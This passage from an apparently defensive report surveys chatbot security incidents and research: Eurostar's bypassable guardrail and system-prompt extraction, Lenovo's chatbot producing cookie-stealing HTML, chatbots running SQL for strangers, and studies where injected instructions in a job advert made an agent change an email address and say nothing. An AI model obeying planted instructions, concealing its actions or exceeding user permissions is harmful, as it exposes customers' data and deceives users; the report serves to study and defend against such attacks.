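The claim is contested, and the evidence for it is thin. Nobody has independently reproduced the answer. After the story spread, Google's AI gave the name by citing the developer's Reddit complaint, so asking again can no longer show whether the name leaked. eWeek's *Did Google AI Leak Unreleased Game Content From a Private Doc?* (2026) also found that the evidence does not establish a leak.

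TechRadar's *Is Google Gemini trained on Google Docs?* reports that fans already knew a character called "Tripod Fish" was planned, so half of the name was public, and that the developer acknowledged the AI had made some mistakes. Both details make a lucky guess more believable. However, the AI also seemed to describe game mechanics that the developer had written down only the day before.

If the developer has the date right, training is an unlikely explanation, since companies do not normally retrain a large model overnight on the previous day's documents. To have read the document, the AI would have had to retrieve it while answering the player's question. Google's statement about training does not directly address retrieval, but retrieval would mean that Google's systems had given a stranger access to a private file, and nobody has produced any sign of such a fault. It seems more likely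 that the AI guessed, or that it drew on a public trace the developer had forgotten. The developer could still test for a continuing leak by planting a marker in a private document.

An AI incident database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has already recorded the claim as fact. Any count of leaks based on such entries will therefore include this case. In text marked as AI-generated, the entry *Google AI Allegedly Leaks Private Game Content from Google Docs* reports Google's denial but classes the case as an incident because the developer's confidential information "was leaked through the AI's outputs".

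### Support desks

Support chatbots work more closely with players' records than chatbot characters do, because tracing a missing purchase requires identifying the player who made it. Vizor, the studio behind the mobile game *Klondike Adventures*, says in a published description that its support bot uses OpenAI's technology and reaches players through Helpshift, a support software company. The bot may process the player's messages, their user or player ID, and "relevant technical account or support information".

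The bot is only for adults. If the account shows that a player is under 18, the chat goes straight to a human. If the account shows no age, the bot may answer by default until the player mentions being a minor. Players can also write "talk to a human" to leave the bot. The check on recorded age works regardless of what the player writes, but without a recorded age, the bot or the surrounding software has to recognize when a player mentions being a minor.

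The phrase about relevant account information in Vizor's privacy notice gives an outsider little basis for judging the risk. Vizor does not specify there whether the bot can look up any account or receives only the details of the player in the chat, or whether it can change anything. A bot that gets one player's details in its prompt resembles a character without tools, and persuading it to misbehave exposes little. If the bot can search by player ID, every search needs an authorisation check.

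Valve, the company that owns Steam, may have been preparing something with much wider access. In April 2026, a content creator known as Gabe Follower found the name "SteamGPT" in newly uncovered Steam files, along with references to support issues and to anti-cheat work for the shooting game *Counter-Strike 2*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Steam files suggest Valve is developing internal 'SteamGPT' AI bot* (2026), the files connect it with an account's age and its "trust score", part of a system that reflects a player's bans and behaviour. TweakTown's *Valve's leaked 'SteamGPT' AI tool may handle support queries* lists what a component called SteamGPTSummary appears to collect:

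- profile information and country
- phone data
- whether the account uses Steam Guard, Valve's extra login protection
- security history and fraud flags
- bans by Valve's anti-cheat system
- playtime

Outlook Respawn interprets the references in the code as signs of an internal tool that could help staff with refunds and account recovery. Tom's Hardware goes further and infers that SteamGPT would control whether an account can be banned, but names in a program are weak evidence for that. The names show what a programmer planned to handle, but not how the parts fit together, who could use them or whether Valve will ever release the tool. The code also shows no public chatbot and no leak of anyone's data.

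If Valve did build such a tool for its staff, it would still process text written by strangers, because support tickets come from the public. Someone trying to steal an account could put instructions in a ticket, hoping the model would read them alongside the fraud flags and write a summary that made the request look genuine to an unsuspecting employee. This would be indirect prompt injection. The employee could still check the original records, but only if staff had not come to rely on the summary instead.

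One alleged leak from a game's support desk involved employees apparently copying a chatbot's text by hand. On 22 October 2026, GamesRadar+'s *Someone's getting fired* reported a complaint from a player of *Arc Raiders*, an online shooter from Embark Studios. The player had contacted support about losing equipment seconds after entering a match. According to screenshots posted on Reddit, support replied with a long message containing about ten exchanges, most of them apparently meant for other people. The message included short prompts asking for a reply and the phrase "ChatGPT said", which suggested that somebody had copied the contents of a ChatGPT window into the support chat. The player claimed to be "user 762" in the chain, where the response matched their complaint.

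Embark had not answered GamesRadar+'s request for comment when the article appeared, so this is still an unconfirmed user report. The screenshots would be easy to forge. Embark could confirm or refute the report from its support records, and any of the other players could help by recognising their own case.

If the report is true, an employee seems to have handled several tickets in one ChatGPT conversation and then pasted all of it to a single customer, so the model was probably not at fault. Because the employee copied the text, the leak required neither prompt injection nor a connection between ChatGPT and Embark's database, and better resistance to manipulation would not have helped. A support system that opened a separate conversation for each ticket, and passed only the finished reply back to that ticket, would have made the mistake much harder to make. The exchanges that GamesRadar+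 quotes concern lost gear and skill trees, so the harm to the other players was probably slight, though a copied refund dispute could have been worse.

### PlayStation accounts and human support

In the most serious recent complaints about game accounts, attackers reportedly gained access through human support staff. In December 2025, the French journalist Nicolas Lellouche described how someone took over his account on the PlayStation Network (PSN), Sony's online service. According to PlayStation LifeStyle's *PlayStation Account Hacking Problem Getting Worse, Sony Silent* (2026), he had posted a screenshot that showed a transaction ID, the reference number of a purchase. The attacker contacted PlayStation Support, gave the number and passed as the owner. In May 2026, Colin Moriarty, a well-known PlayStation podcaster, reportedly had his account taken over too.

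Reports differ about how much proof the agents wanted. GamingHQ's *PlayStation Users Report Serious PSN Account Takeover Exploit* (2026) says they required a PSN ID (the account's public name) and a valid transaction ID. Washington (2026), in *PlayStation account hacks targeting media personalities shine light on major security vulnerability*, relays a claim that they would accept the last four digits of a payment card instead of an order number. PlayStation LifeStyle reports that public information was enough in Moriarty's case, and that he had published no transaction details. Different agents may have applied different standards, or his attacker may have obtained a receipt some other way. Sony has not published the rules its agents follow.

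Once that proof was accepted, someone using Sony's internal support system reportedly changed the email address on the account and switched off two-factor authentication. A stronger password would not have helped Lellouche and Moriarty, because the agent could remove the account's protection. The PlayStation takeovers went further than the Instagram breach, where two-factor authentication very probably stopped the attackers at the login.

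Sony's support desk apparently failed without any AI, but the permission at fault is the same one that made Instagram's assistant dangerous. Both could give an outsider control of an account on evidence that a stranger can obtain. A human agent can notice a nervous caller or an odd story, which a simple check of an email address cannot. But if the procedure accepts a transaction ID as sufficient proof, an agent who follows it correctly will hand over the account.

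A transaction ID is also an especially poor secret because its owner cannot change it, whereas a bank can replace a card whose number has leaked. Lellouche told an agent how the attacker had got in, and the agent assured him that Sony had flagged the problem, but the attacker kept returning with the same number. In June, Wccftech's *Critical PlayStation Network Security Issue Still Hasn’t Been Addressed* (2026) reported that Lellouche had lost the account yet again.

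A chatbot can still be riskier than a human agent, because an attacker who finds a sentence that works on it can send that sentence thousands of times without waiting in a queue. Instagram's losses ran into the thousands within about six weeks. The scale of the PlayStation takeovers is unknown, and they may involve more than one method. GamesRadar+'s *Sony reportedly investigating as PS5 users report hackers posing as children* describes a later wave, in which intruders had themselves added to victims' accounts as children and apparently got around two-factor authentication.

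On a call with investors in early November 2026, Sony's finance chief, Lin Tao, apologised for "a series of incidents" (quoted in Parreno, 2026, *Fans Demands Sony Investigate PSN Accounts Being Sold In Black Market*). Tao described them as different incidents, blamed increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks and declined to give details. Tao's statement confirms that something went wrong with customers' accounts, but not the story about transaction IDs.

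### The Discord token in Arc Raiders

*Arc Raiders* also had a confirmed data-handling fault earlier in the year, in its connection to the chat service Discord. Timothy Meadows, a computer engineer, found that when players linked their Discord accounts to the game, it wrote the text of private Discord messages into an ordinary log file on the player's computer, along with a bearer token for the account. A bearer token gives access to whoever holds it, without further proof of identity. Meadows told Embark and, after about a month without an answer, published his findings in early March 2026, according to *ARC Raiders Players Open To Serious Security Breach, See If You're Affected* (Smith, 2026).

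Meadows wrote that the log contained a "full" token, which some coverage reported as a player's full account credentials. He first thought that anyone holding the token could send messages as the player, but corrected himself because the permission in question covered only voice settings. The log held a complete token, but the public evidence does not show that the token gave full control of the account.

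Even a limited token should not appear in a log. Programmers read logs to find out why a program failed, and they don't need a working credential or the text of private conversations to do that. Logging either one breaches least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs. Neither company explained in its public statement why the game had to handle players' private messages.

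Embark acknowledged that the integration had "logged excessive user information", released a fix and promised a deeper audit. It told players that their data had not left their machines and that it would not keep any. In a statement reproduced in Insider Gaming's *ARC Raiders Has Been Silently Recording Your Discord DMs*, Discord blamed debugging features intended for developers and pointed out that reading the data required access to the device or the files. An engineer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Arc Raiders was accidentally recording Discord conversations* (2026) blamed Discord's code for not removing sensitive information before passing events to the log. Discord's fix at least partly supports him. Its *Change Log* (2026) records a release on 5 March that filters the bearer token from logs at every level of detail and limits finished games to logging warnings and errors.

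No chatbot was involved, and there is no evidence that an outsider read the logs. But Meadows warned that players might upload such files with a crash or bug report. A support chatbot that opened the attachment would have a working token and someone's private messages in its prompt, even though nobody had decided to give it access to Discord.

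## Chatbots that queried a company database for anyone who asked

The Discord token reached a log by accident, but companies also connect chatbots to sensitive data on purpose. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a client's chatbot that resisted an hour of prompt injection attempts and then returned 100 rows of customer data in response to an ordinary request.

### A hundred rows of customer data

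Black Lantern Security monitors its clients' internet-facing systems. A routine scan found a new web application, a development copy of a chatbot that automatically logged the tester in as an administrator. A dashboard showed the chat history.

The chatbot resisted every attempt to make it break its instructions, but it did explain how it worked. It turned each request into a query in SQL, the language programs use with most databases, and passed the query to what it called "SQL analytics agents", which ran it on a database server. It also showed the tester the queries and listed the tables the agents could read.

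The tester began altering the queries, and most of the altered versions ran. The chatbot still refused requests to run operating-system commands or reveal the server's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), but it accepted requests for data. When the tester asked for everything in a table with "customer hierarchy" in its name, the chatbot replied that the table was too large and offered the first 100 entries, which the tester accepted. Black Lantern describes the result as obviously valid customer data, though it doesn't say how it checked. The client took the application down before the end of the business day.

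The web application treated the tester as an administrator, while the agents sent every query to the database, no matter who was typing. The agents' login could read at least one table of customer records, but Black Lantern does not report which login it was or what else it allowed.

The most obvious missing control was authentication. The application never established who the visitor was, and a working login page would have kept the tester out. An authorisation check alone might not have, because the application had already labelled a stranger as an administrator, and administrators may be allowed to see every row. The last way to limit the damage was to restrict the data the agents could reach. A development copy doesn't need real customer data, so the client could have connected it to a database of invented customers.

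Black Lantern reported the fault as excessive agency rather than prompt injection. The chatbot had followed its instructions, which allowed it to fetch whatever data the user requested.

### Three other assessments

Synack, a company that pays outside researchers to test its clients' systems, accepted a report of a similar fault two years earlier. *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* (Pandya, 2024) describes a login page that accepted any username and led to a chatbot that answered questions about employees by running SQL. Pandya asked how many departments the organisation had, and the chatbot answered 73. Pandya then found that it would also run queries supplied by the user.

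One of these queries showed that the chatbot connected to the database as `postgres`, the usual name for the administrator account in the PostgreSQL database system. Pandya later found that the chatbot could also list and read files on the server. By default, only accounts with administrator powers can use PostgreSQL's function for listing files, so the chatbot's login probably had full control of the database. The system had neither a real login page nor a database account limited to the tables the chatbot needed. Pandya took only ten rows from a table of people as proof, not the whole database as the article's title suggests.

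The tester from AppSec Labs, using an ordinary customer chat, got the support chatbot to call the administrators' function for exporting the list of users without having to break the login. Nothing checked the customer's role before the export ran. AppSec Labs does not say which credentials the requests carried. Either the chat software had administrator rights, or the export function did not require them.

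Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that a fault like this usually exists already, and that the model only passes an attacker's request to it. That fits the AppSec Labs case, because the export function would presumably have given the same list to anyone whose request reached it. Still, the chatbot may have given every customer access to a function that only machines on the company's network could reach before.

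The choice of model can also affect the risk. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application whose chatbot could send web requests, and tried to make it contact addresses that should have been off limits. They ran the same attacks on the same faulty application with seven models, and susceptibility varied substantially between models.

In the last of the four assessments, the testers obtained an administrator's username and password without using the model. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes a large organisation's AI assistant that they examined for the German firm Security Research Labs (SRLabs). The code that the assistant's web page sent to every browser contained the address of its backend, which ran on Django, a framework for building web applications, with debug mode switched on. A single malformed request produced an error page intended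 for programmers, which included the administrator's login details.

With that password, the researchers could read every conversation and uploaded file. They also found live access tokens that Microsoft's identity service had issued to the assistant's users. One token let its holder look up anyone in a directory of millions of employee accounts, which the researchers confirmed with a sample request. The operator should have turned off debug mode and required a second proof of identity for the administrator's account. It could also have requested tokens with narrower permissions, so that a stolen one would not expose the whole directory.

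Rehme and colleagues began their review after news of a break-in at the consulting firm McKinsey. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security start-up CodeWall, reports that an automated attack program got into the database behind McKinsey's internal chatbot, Lilli, in February 2026. The program found 22 entry points that required no login. One of them saved users' searches, and its programmers had parameterised the values in each request but inserted the field names directly into the SQL command. This allowed a traditional SQL injection attack, in which Lilli's model did not write the query. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages within reach, but says it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm the faults and their extent.

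Anonymous accounts like the four above can show how a fault works, but not how common it is. None of the firms reports how many chatbots it tested without getting in. SRLabs' *AI Security* calls the debug-mode example "One case, not a population" and notes that a study of how often such faults occur has yet to be done. The firm also reports that the easiest way into the AI systems it has tested has been an ordinary fault, such as a service account with more access than it needs. However, SRLabs tests configuration and identity before it tests the model, so it will tend to find ordinary faults first.

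The cases also differ in how much the chatbot itself contributed to the problem. If Black Lantern's client or Synack's client had used an ordinary search page with the same broken login and database access, a stranger could have read the same records. The chatbot mattered more in the AppSec Labs case, because it let a customer use a function that no customer should have been able to reach.

### Fixed lookups and queries written by a model

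How much a customer can reach through a chatbot depends heavily on who writes the database query. In the fictional game with 5 million accounts, a programmer wrote the query behind the purchase tool in advance:

`SELECT item, price FROM purchases WHERE account = ?`

The question mark is a placeholder for an account number. The model can supply that number but cannot change the rest of the query, and the software can check the number against the logged-in account. In a stricter version, the software takes the number from the session instead of from the model. Then, even if an attacker completely manipulated the model, it could retrieve only the purchases of account 731 during that player's session.

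The game's developers could instead give the model a description of the tables and let it write the whole query. If the owner of account 731 asked how much they had spent, the model might produce:

`SELECT SUM(price) FROM purchases WHERE account = 731`

This query answers a question for which nobody built a tool. But the model also wrote the condition that limits the query to one player's records, and without it the query would add up everyone's spending. Parameterised queries do not prevent this, because the model writes the command itself. Checking for the right account number is not enough either, because a query can contain 731 and still read every row. The software has to work out which records the query would return, or the database has to restrict them.

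Developers accept this risk because fixed tools are limiting. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that if a *prompt injection* defence allows only pre-defined queries, developers must predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a serious drawback for the game's business analysts, who might ask about sales of one item in Brazil today and refunds tomorrow. It matters much less in customer support, where most players ask about the same few things. Black Lantern's client had apparently given the public the kind of tool that analysts need.

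A compromise is to let the model write a query but not read the results. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes such a design, in which text planted in the database cannot influence the model that writes the analysis code, because that model never processes the data. But if the query reads other people's records, those records can still appear in the table or chart that the user receives.

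### An early experiment on model-written queries

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues tested what happens when the model is the only safeguard. They built a job listings website with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software. LangChain gave the model the user's question and a description of the database tables, ran the SQL the model wrote, and returned the results so the model could write an answer. The chatbot's login could read and change everything in the database.

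The researchers tried seven attacks 30 times each. Where possible, they tested both a chatbot limited to one query per question and an "agent" that could run several. Six of the attacks succeeded every time. The other, which planted a false answer in the database, worked in 60% of attempts on the agent.

In three of the attacks, the researchers simply asked the chatbot to change someone's phone number or show the contents of the users table. LangChain's standard prompt did not forbid changing data or reading other users' details, so these requests broke no instruction, as in the Black Lantern case.

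The researchers then added the logged-in user's number to the prompt, with a rule that the chatbot should return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record whose user number was both 2 and 1. No record can meet that condition, so the database returned nothing. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model left out the requirement that the user number be 1, even though the prompt still contained the correct number.

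The most damaging attack was indirect. The researchers put instructions in a job advertisement, where an ordinary user of the site could have placed them. When another user asked the agent for job descriptions, it read the advertisement and changed a third person's email address to the attacker's. It then answered the question without mentioning the advertisement, so the user saw nothing wrong.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models, using simpler wording for most of them. Two were too unreliable to run the agent at all. GPT-4 was the most resistant. The email attack failed on it, but all the other attacks on chatbots with added rules worked. Companies have long since replaced these models, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest.

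The defences that the researchers tested depend less on the model. They added a chatbot to an existing bookshop application and confirmed that their attacks worked there before trying four measures:

- A database login with permission only to read blocked every attempt to change data. It would not have stopped the tester in the Black Lantern case, who only read data.
- Software rewrote each query so that it could see only the current user's rows in sensitive tables. This took an average of 1.87 milliseconds and resembles row-level security, which does the same job inside the database.
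- The application fetched the user's own records before the conversation began, so the model did not need to query for them. This becomes expensive when there are many records, because they all take up space in the prompt.
- A second model inspected query results for planted instructions before the chatbot read them. It added about 0.4 seconds, and an attacker could try to fool it too.

Together, the four measures stopped all seven attacks. But query rewriting depends on knowing who the current user is, so it might not have restricted anything at Black Lantern's client, where every visitor became an administrator.

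### Tests of newer models

Models have become much better at writing SQL since 2023, but they still don't reliably respect permissions, even when nobody attacks them. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) gave models a question, a description of a database and a list of what the user's job allowed them to see. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6%, 10.5% and 17.8% of cases on three sets of questions, the last of which had the most complex databases.

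On the middle set, four small open models had violation rates of 65% or slightly more. About 65% of the requests in that set should have been refused, and these models refused almost none, so they seem to have ignored the permissions altogether.

Some violations in this test did not involve forbidden data. On the middle set, the smaller GPT-5-mini broke the rules in about 194 of 1,534 cases, but only about 69 of its queries used columns that the user could not see. In nearly all the others, it used permitted columns to answer a question that it should have declined, which risks a wrong answer more than a leak. Removing the forbidden columns from the description made this model use them more often, about 144 times, apparently by guessing their names. The same change reduced such queries in the other four models that the researchers compared.

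Fei and Yang recommend that the database, rather than the model, continue to enforce permissions, since it can reject a forbidden query before returning any data. Their main test covers access to whole columns, such as whether a sales analyst may see employees' departments. Letting players see their own purchases but not those of strangers requires restricting access to rows, so these percentages do not directly measure the risk in a customer chatbot.

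Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested attacks on six systems that use a model to analyse databases. Four were open-source projects and two were commercial services (Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent). One weakness they describe is a service account shared by all users, so the database cannot apply each person's own permissions.

The researchers also tried planting SQL in stored text, testing 25 versions of the attack on each system. The attack had an unauthorised effect in none of the tests on Databricks, 6 on BigQuery, and between 0 and 12 on each open-source system. Newer models were not consistently safer. On one open-source system, the attack worked 6 times with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 12 times with GPT-5.2. These comparisons are rough because each is based on only 25 tests.

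Wang and colleagues also describe a leak that can occur even if the system checks every query correctly. Suppose an analyst may see total tax payments but not any individual's. The analyst asks for the total across all regions, and then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Subtracting the second from the first gives that person's exact payment. When the user chose each query, this kind of attack succeeded in 3 of 25 tests on BigQuery and none on Databricks. It succeeded 3 times on BigQuery and once on Databricks when the researchers gave the system a broad goal and let it plan the queries itself. A support chatbot that can read only the logged-in customer's rows avoids this problem, because it has no totals about other people to subtract.

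## The Eurostar and Lenovo customer-service chatbots

Even a chatbot that cannot query a customer database can endanger customer data if other software uses text from the chat without checking it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated weaknesses of this kind in the live customer-service chatbots of Eurostar, which runs high-speed trains between London and mainland Europe, and the computer maker Lenovo. The Eurostar tests exposed no customer records. At Lenovo, support staff opened the same conversations as customers, so an attacker could have taken over the staff's login sessions.

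### How Eurostar's guardrail check failed

Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners tested Eurostar's chatbot under the company's disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to report security faults. Donald published his findings in December 2025, and Willing (2025) quotes them at length in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. Donald listed four flaws: prompt injection, HTML injection, a guardrail that an attacker could bypass, and conversation identifiers that the server did not verify.

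Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) explains that a language model has no memory of earlier messages, so the chat software has to send it the whole conversation each time. At Eurostar, the visitor's browser sent the full history to the server with every new message. A guardrail screened new messages for forbidden content, and those that passed could receive a cryptographic signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text.

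The server checked the signature on only the latest message. Suppose a visitor asks about luggage, gets an answer and then asks about bicycles. The browser sends all three messages, which the visitor can edit first because the browser runs on their own computer. An attacker could replace the luggage question, but not the bicycle question, with a forbidden instruction. The guardrail would approve the bicycle question, and the model would receive the forbidden instruction as part of an apparently approved conversation. The server would have caught the change if it had required a valid signature on every message.

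Donald got past the guardrail this way, then used prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

### Forged conversations on other websites

Eurostar's mistake is common. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that website owners use to add chatbots to their sites. Eight of them, installed on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking whether it had been altered. An attacker could therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies. In seven of the eight, an attacker could also add messages tagged as instructions from the operator, which models prioritize.

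The researchers measured the effect on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. They obtained the system prompt from 1% of the sites by asking for it and from 56% by forging a message from the operator. Most of the prompts they obtained were harmless variations on standard templates.

Forging a chatbot's earlier messages matters more when the chatbot has tools. In a laboratory copy, the researchers gave 11 models a tool for posting to a company's internal chat and a system prompt that told them to stick to their role. The models posted a malicious link in 42 of 110 trials when the attacker's instructions arrived as an ordinary user message, and in 74 when the researchers forged the instructions as the chatbot's own earlier words.

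A guardrail can also miss part of a conversation when nobody has forged the history. In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, the developer abhisekmazumdar reported that two guardrails for Drupal, a system for building websites, received the full history but checked only the last message. If such a system kept rejected messages in the history, a user could send a forbidden instruction, have it rejected, and then send a harmless question. The guardrail would check only the question, but the model would receive both messages.

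### Web code and conversation identifiers

In its system prompt, Eurostar told the chatbot to answer in HTML, the language of web pages, so that its answers could include links to help articles. The chat window inserted this HTML into the page without removing unsafe code. HTML can contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs. Once Donald could steer the model, he could make it return any HTML he chose, and his browser treated the result as part of Eurostar's page. He tried only harmless examples, but the flaw allowed cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs on a trusted site and can use whatever access the site has given the visitor's browser.

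Donald's code ran only in his own browser, which security specialists call "self-XSS". Eurostar labelled each conversation and message with a UUID, a long identifier that is normally too random to guess, but its server also accepted invented values such as "1" or "hello". Donald reasoned that an attacker might have been able to use this flaw to place harmful HTML in a conversation and have the site replay it in another customer's chat.

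He did not test this. It would work only if Eurostar's server stored conversations and showed them to anyone who supplied the right identifier. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that it did. The browser sent the full chat history with every message, so the chatbot did not need a stored copy to answer, but Eurostar may have kept one for other purposes.

### What the Eurostar test reached

Donald obtained the chatbot's instructions and the name of its model, but no customer's data. Pen Test Partners said it had not tried to reach other customers' data, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, so the test does not show that other people's conversations were safe. Hackaday, however, reports that Donald was unable to reach that data.

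Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems, that no sensitive customer data was at risk and that a customer login protected all data. If so, even an attacker with complete control of the model could not have used it to retrieve anyone's booking. The statement is less reassuring about the conversations themselves, because customers may type names and booking numbers into them.

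mldangelo, in *eurostar chatbot analysis*, argues that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities at all. This critic, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for attacking language models in tests, points out that Donald showed no unauthorised action and no effect on another user. Anthropic and xAI even publish some of their own system prompts. On this view, the unsafe display of HTML was the one clear security bug, and a minor one while attackers could aim it only at themselves.

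That is a fair estimate of the damage, and Donald saw a larger risk once such a chatbot could access personal data or account details. Eurostar has been cautious about this in its separate app inside ChatGPT. Travellers can choose a train and check fares there, but the app sends them to eurostar.com to book and pay, according to Travolution's *Eurostar is full steam ahead as it becomes first rail operator*.

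### The disclosure dispute

Pen Test Partners emailed its report to Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and wrote again a week later, but got no answer to either email. On 7 July the firm reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar told the firm to use its disclosure programme, which the firm had already done, and then said it had no record of the report. After the first email, Eurostar had outsourced the programme and opened a new reporting form. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost in the process.

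According to Pen Test Partners, a Eurostar security executive also suggested that the researchers' continued attempts to draw attention to the flaws could look like blackmail. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that he had made none. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged it had overlooked the original email.

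Eurostar told City AM that it encourages responsible disclosure and had addressed any issues "promptly". That is hard to reconcile with nearly a month of silence, unless the company counts from the day it found the report. It is also unclear whether the repairs were complete. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald saying he did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

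### Lenovo's support desk

mldangelo named several conditions that would have made the Eurostar bug serious, and one of them was that support agents could see the chat transcripts. Lenovo's chatbot, Lena, met that condition. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could transfer a customer to a human agent, who then opened the same conversation. In August 2025, Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reported that a single message of 400 characters could turn this transfer into an attack on the agent.

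The message began with an ordinary question about a laptop. It then asked for the answer in HTML, including an image at an address that did not exist. HTML lets a page specify what the browser should do when an image fails to load, and the message asked for code that would send the browser's cookies to a server the attacker controlled. A session cookie is data that lets a website recognise a logged-in user without asking for the password on every page. Like the Discord token in the *Arc Raiders* log, it can give access to whoever holds it.

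Lena produced the HTML, and Lenovo's server saved it in the conversation history. An attacker chatting as a customer got only their own cookies when their browser displayed the conversation and ran the code. But if the attacker asked for a human, the agent's browser loaded the saved conversation, ran the same code and sent the attacker the agent's cookies. The attacker could then use those cookies to impersonate the agent in the support system. Lena did not need access to customers' records, because the agent's session might already provide it. Cybernews warned that an attacker might be able to read active chats with other customers and perhaps past conversations.

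Cybernews reports that it captured session cookies, and that transferring the chat to a human agent exposes that agent's cookies too. It says someone could log in with a captured cookie, but does not report doing so. It also suggests that attackers might run system commands and move on to other computers in Lenovo's network, but it did not attempt this. Attackers would probably have needed another weakness to do this, since browsers normally prevent a script on a web page from running commands on the computer.

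Lenovo acknowledged the XSS vulnerability, said it had promptly assessed the risk and taken corrective action, and thanked the researchers for reporting it responsibly. In the statement Cybernews printed, the company did not mention whether it had searched its logs for earlier misuse. Fisher (2025) wrote in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* that nothing suggested bad actors had accessed customer data.

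The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) classes the case as an incident in which harm "has already occurred", on the grounds that attackers "could steal data". The evidence indicates that the flaw was demonstrated on a live system, but no public source shows a breach.

### Cleaning the output

Eurostar and Lenovo both trusted the model's text as if their own programmers had written it, although visitors could largely control what it contained. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian distinguish a reflected attack, in which the chat window runs the code immediately, from a stored attack, in which the software saves the code and later shows it to another user. Donald demonstrated a reflected attack at Eurostar, while Lenovo's saved history made a stored attack possible.

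Their example of a reflected attack, on the chat interface of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, also shows why filtering customers' messages is not enough. The attacker sent an encoded script that looked like random letters and digits, and asked the model to decode it. The browser then ran the decoded script. A filter that searched incoming messages for web code could have missed the script, because the readable code first appeared in the model's reply.

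The standard remedy is output encoding, which *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends for text a model produces. Before displaying a reply, ordinary software replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML. For example, it changes `<` to `&lt;` so the browser shows the symbol instead of reading it as the start of a command. Encoding everything would also disable the links to Eurostar's help articles. To keep them, the model could return only an article's number, and ordinary software could look up the address and build the link.

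Every screen that shows the text needs this protection, including those that support staff use. Cybernews also recommends a Content Security Policy, a rule that limits which servers a page may load scripts and images from. Operators can also mark session cookies as unreadable by scripts. That would stop a script from copying an agent's cookie, but not from acting within the agent's open session.

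Displaying a chatbot's replies unsafely can endanger customers as well as staff. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* demonstrates an attack using a PDF invoice with web code and instructions hidden in white text. When a customer uploaded the invoice to a bank's AI assistant and asked it to add the payee, the code in the assistant's reply hijacked the customer's session.

### Checking every message and binding each conversation

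The simplest way to fix a guardrail like Eurostar's is to keep the conversation on the server and accept only the new message from the browser. Some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied already did this, or stored the conversation with the model's provider. After the researchers reported their findings, the maker of the most popular plugin blocked the forgeries. The second most popular plugin began to log a warning but still accepted them.

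An operator that leaves the chat history in the browser has to verify all of it on the server. The signatures should cover each message's text and position and the conversation's identifier. Otherwise an attacker could reorder approved messages or copy them in from another conversation. The guardrail also has to check the messages together, because someone can spread a forbidden request over several that look harmless. Even then, persistent attackers may find wording that gets through.

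A server needs to check who owns a conversation identifier. If Eurostar's server had required only the UUID format, it would have rejected "hello" but not a well-formed identifier that belonged to someone else. A server should create each identifier itself, record which session it belongs to and refuse it from any other. In the fictional game, a request from account 732 for a conversation that account 731 had started would then fail, even with the right identifier. For visitors who have not logged in, the server can tie the identifier to a random session cookie. This check would not have protected Lenovo's support agents, who had a legitimate reason to open their customers' conversations.

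## McDonald's hiring chatbot and the Drift chat integration: data lost without any prompt

At Eurostar, nobody tested whether one customer's conversation identifier would open another customer's chat. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry ran a similar test on McHire, the website where people apply for jobs at McDonald's restaurants, and received strangers' records. The site's chatbot came from Paradox.ai, a vendor that supplies hiring chatbots to many large companies.

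### A guessable password and a guessable number

Applicants on McHire chat with a bot named Olivia, which collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. Carroll and Curry write in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh) that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the platform. They first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed because the bot seemed to choose from a list of prepared replies.

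The researchers then found the login page for restaurant owners. A small link there led to a separate login for Paradox staff, where the researchers entered 123456 as both the username and the password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox, but they still had not seen any real applicant's data.

To learn how the system worked, the researchers applied for a job at one of the test restaurants, then opened the application from the restaurant's side. Their browser requested the application by its ID number, which was about 64,185,742. When they tried lower numbers, the server returned the records of other people who had applied to McDonald's. These included names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses and everything the applicants had entered in the forms. Each record also contained an access token that would let anyone log in as the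 applicant and read their chat with Olivia, the hiring chatbot.

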